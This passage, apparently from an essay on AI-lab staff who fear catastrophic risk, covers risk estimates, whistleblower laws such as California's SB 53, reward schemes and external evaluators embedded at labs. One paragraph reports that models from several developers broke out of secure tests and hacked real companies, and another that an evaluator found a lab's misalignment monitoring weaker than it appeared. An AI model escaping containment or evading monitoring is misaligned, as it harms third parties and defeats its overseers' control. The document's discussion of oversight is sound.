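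A researcher who worries about her own motives could write down in advance what a rival would have to do to earn her trust, and give the list to someone outside the industry. In November OpenAI published its record of how quickly its base models had improved, which would be a useful test of such a list. Zarkesh calls the publication an act of good faith, because companies guard this information closely and OpenAI had no promise that others would do the same. But Zarkesh concedes that OpenAI may favour a limit based on these figures because such a limit would suit the company.

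### If the risk is 10 percent

When Hubinger backed Coxon, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he still judged current models low-risk.

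The figure is Hubinger's estimate, and it is about twice the median in the surveys of AI researchers. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, and that many serious researchers give a far lower figure. Hubinger knows the most capable systems better than most of the survey respondents do, but he also chose a career in preventing this disaster.

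If he is right, the harm is neither rare nor distant. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, several times a healthy 35-year-old's yearly chance of dying from anything else. Yet each person responsible might have only a weak personal incentive to stop. Suppose that 10,000 people contribute equally to a 10 percent risk, and that each resignation would lower it in proportion. A researcher who resigned would cut her own chance of being killed by one in 100,000, and few people would give up a career for that. She would also prevent 80,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. Even if her departure achieved only a hundredth of that because the company replaced her, it would prevent 800.

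A high estimate should therefore matter most to people who already give considerable weight to strangers' lives, and to governments, which can act for everyone at once.

Hubinger's two judgements are compatible, because the danger he describes comes from systems more capable than today's. But together they could make it hard to know when to stop. Each new model may seem only slightly riskier than the last, and years of uneventful releases may make staff less cautious. A company could guard against this by deciding beforehand which test results would make it pause, which is the kind of commitment that Anthropic removed.

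AI developers now get some warnings. Marks pointed out that models from several developers had recently broken out of secure tests and hacked into real companies. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents. OpenAI also told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### What outsiders do not see

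The record overrepresents people who did something public. Researchers who decide that the risk is acceptable and go back to work don't make the news, and neither do those who are frightened but stay for the money. Coxon told Time that many colleagues felt almost resigned, having accepted that the race would happen, and tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Quiet influence is just as hard to see. A researcher might persuade her manager to delay a release for a month and never mention it outside the company. If this happens often, the argument for staying is much stronger than the public record suggests, but if it almost never happens, people who stay for influence are mistaken about what they achieve. Employees are unreliable sources on their own successes because they need to believe in them.

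An outside body could find out more by surveying every employee anonymously. It could ask employees whether they had raised a safety concern in the past year, what the company changed as a result, and what they had decided not to say. Ideally, it would ask former employees the same questions, including those who left without a public statement.

### Whistleblower laws

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, so they may not protect a researcher who warns that her company's next model has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out this gap and asked companies not to retaliate against people who raised such risks.

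Legislators have since responded to the problem. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in 2025. The European Union's AI Act extended an existing whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

| | Whom it protects | Danger that breaks no law | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
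| California's SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Covered if it is specific, substantial and arises from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
| EU directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Covered only if the conduct breaches EU law or defeats its purpose | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
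| Proposed US federal act | Employees and contractors | Covered if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress and managers |

The European law can cover reports of serious danger because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. A researcher could report her employer for breaching that duty if it ignored such a danger. SB 53 goes further in one respect, since it protects reports of a danger even when the company has broken no rules. It also requires large developers to let staff report such dangers anonymously within the company.

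Neither law would clearly have protected the people in the best-known cases of 2026. Coxon trained models, so he may not have counted as someone responsible for managing safety incidents. He also spoke to the public, and SB 53 does not protect public statements. Korbak's work was closer to the kind the law covers, but METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The word "specific" could exclude a general belief like Hubinger's, though it should cover a concealed test result showing that a particular model could help someone make a pathogen.

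State protections may also not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, criticises Anthropic's draft federal bill partly for how much state law it would have overridden.

Even a good law against retaliation leaves a researcher with much to lose. If her company says it fired her for mishandling information and she says it was for raising a danger, she may spend years in court. The law also does nothing for someone who resigns and loses unvested shares. A company could let some of those shares vest if the researcher had first reported a serious concern to the board and an independent panel found it reasonable. The panel would need to be strict, because anyone planning to leave would have a financial reason to report a concern.

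### Paying people to report

Some American laws pay whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government can receive up to 30 percent of the money it recovers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 41 percent of the cases in health care and 14 percent in other industries. Rewards are often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills, but health care also differs in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. Most of the employees who were named as whistleblowers said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

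This model fits catastrophic risk badly because there is no money to recover when someone prevents a disaster. The largest fine under California's law is $1 million, so even a 30 percent share would be $300,000, or 1.5 percent of a $20 million shareholding. A fixed reward for revealing a specific breach, such as hiding a test result, would be more practical. It might still put off people who would have reported out of duty, as small payments put off charity collectors.

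Aviation uses a cheaper kind of reward. American pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes their names. The regulator learns about near misses it would otherwise never hear of. Benton wants stricter reporting of near misses in AI, and a similar promise of leniency could encourage engineers to report them. But it would protect engineers only from the regulator, and they may be more afraid of their employers.

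### Evaluators inside the company

Someone who is not an employee can look for dangers without risking a career at the company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

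This kind of access has already led to criticism. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR thought the claim was probably correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and it judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

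Evaluators could also confirm to rivals that a company has slowed down. Zarkesh warns that even with inspection, each company will have to trust the others to respect the spirit of any agreement, since it will contain ambiguities.

Evaluators have their own incentives. They depend on the company for access, and may hope to work there or have worked there already. Someone like Benton knows where to look, but may find it hard to judge former colleagues harshly. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings could decline to renew the arrangement unless a law required one.

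Evaluators will also learn much from the staff around them. An engineer may know that a test was badly designed long before any document shows it. Whether she says so will depend on what her contract allows and on what happened to the last person who spoke up.
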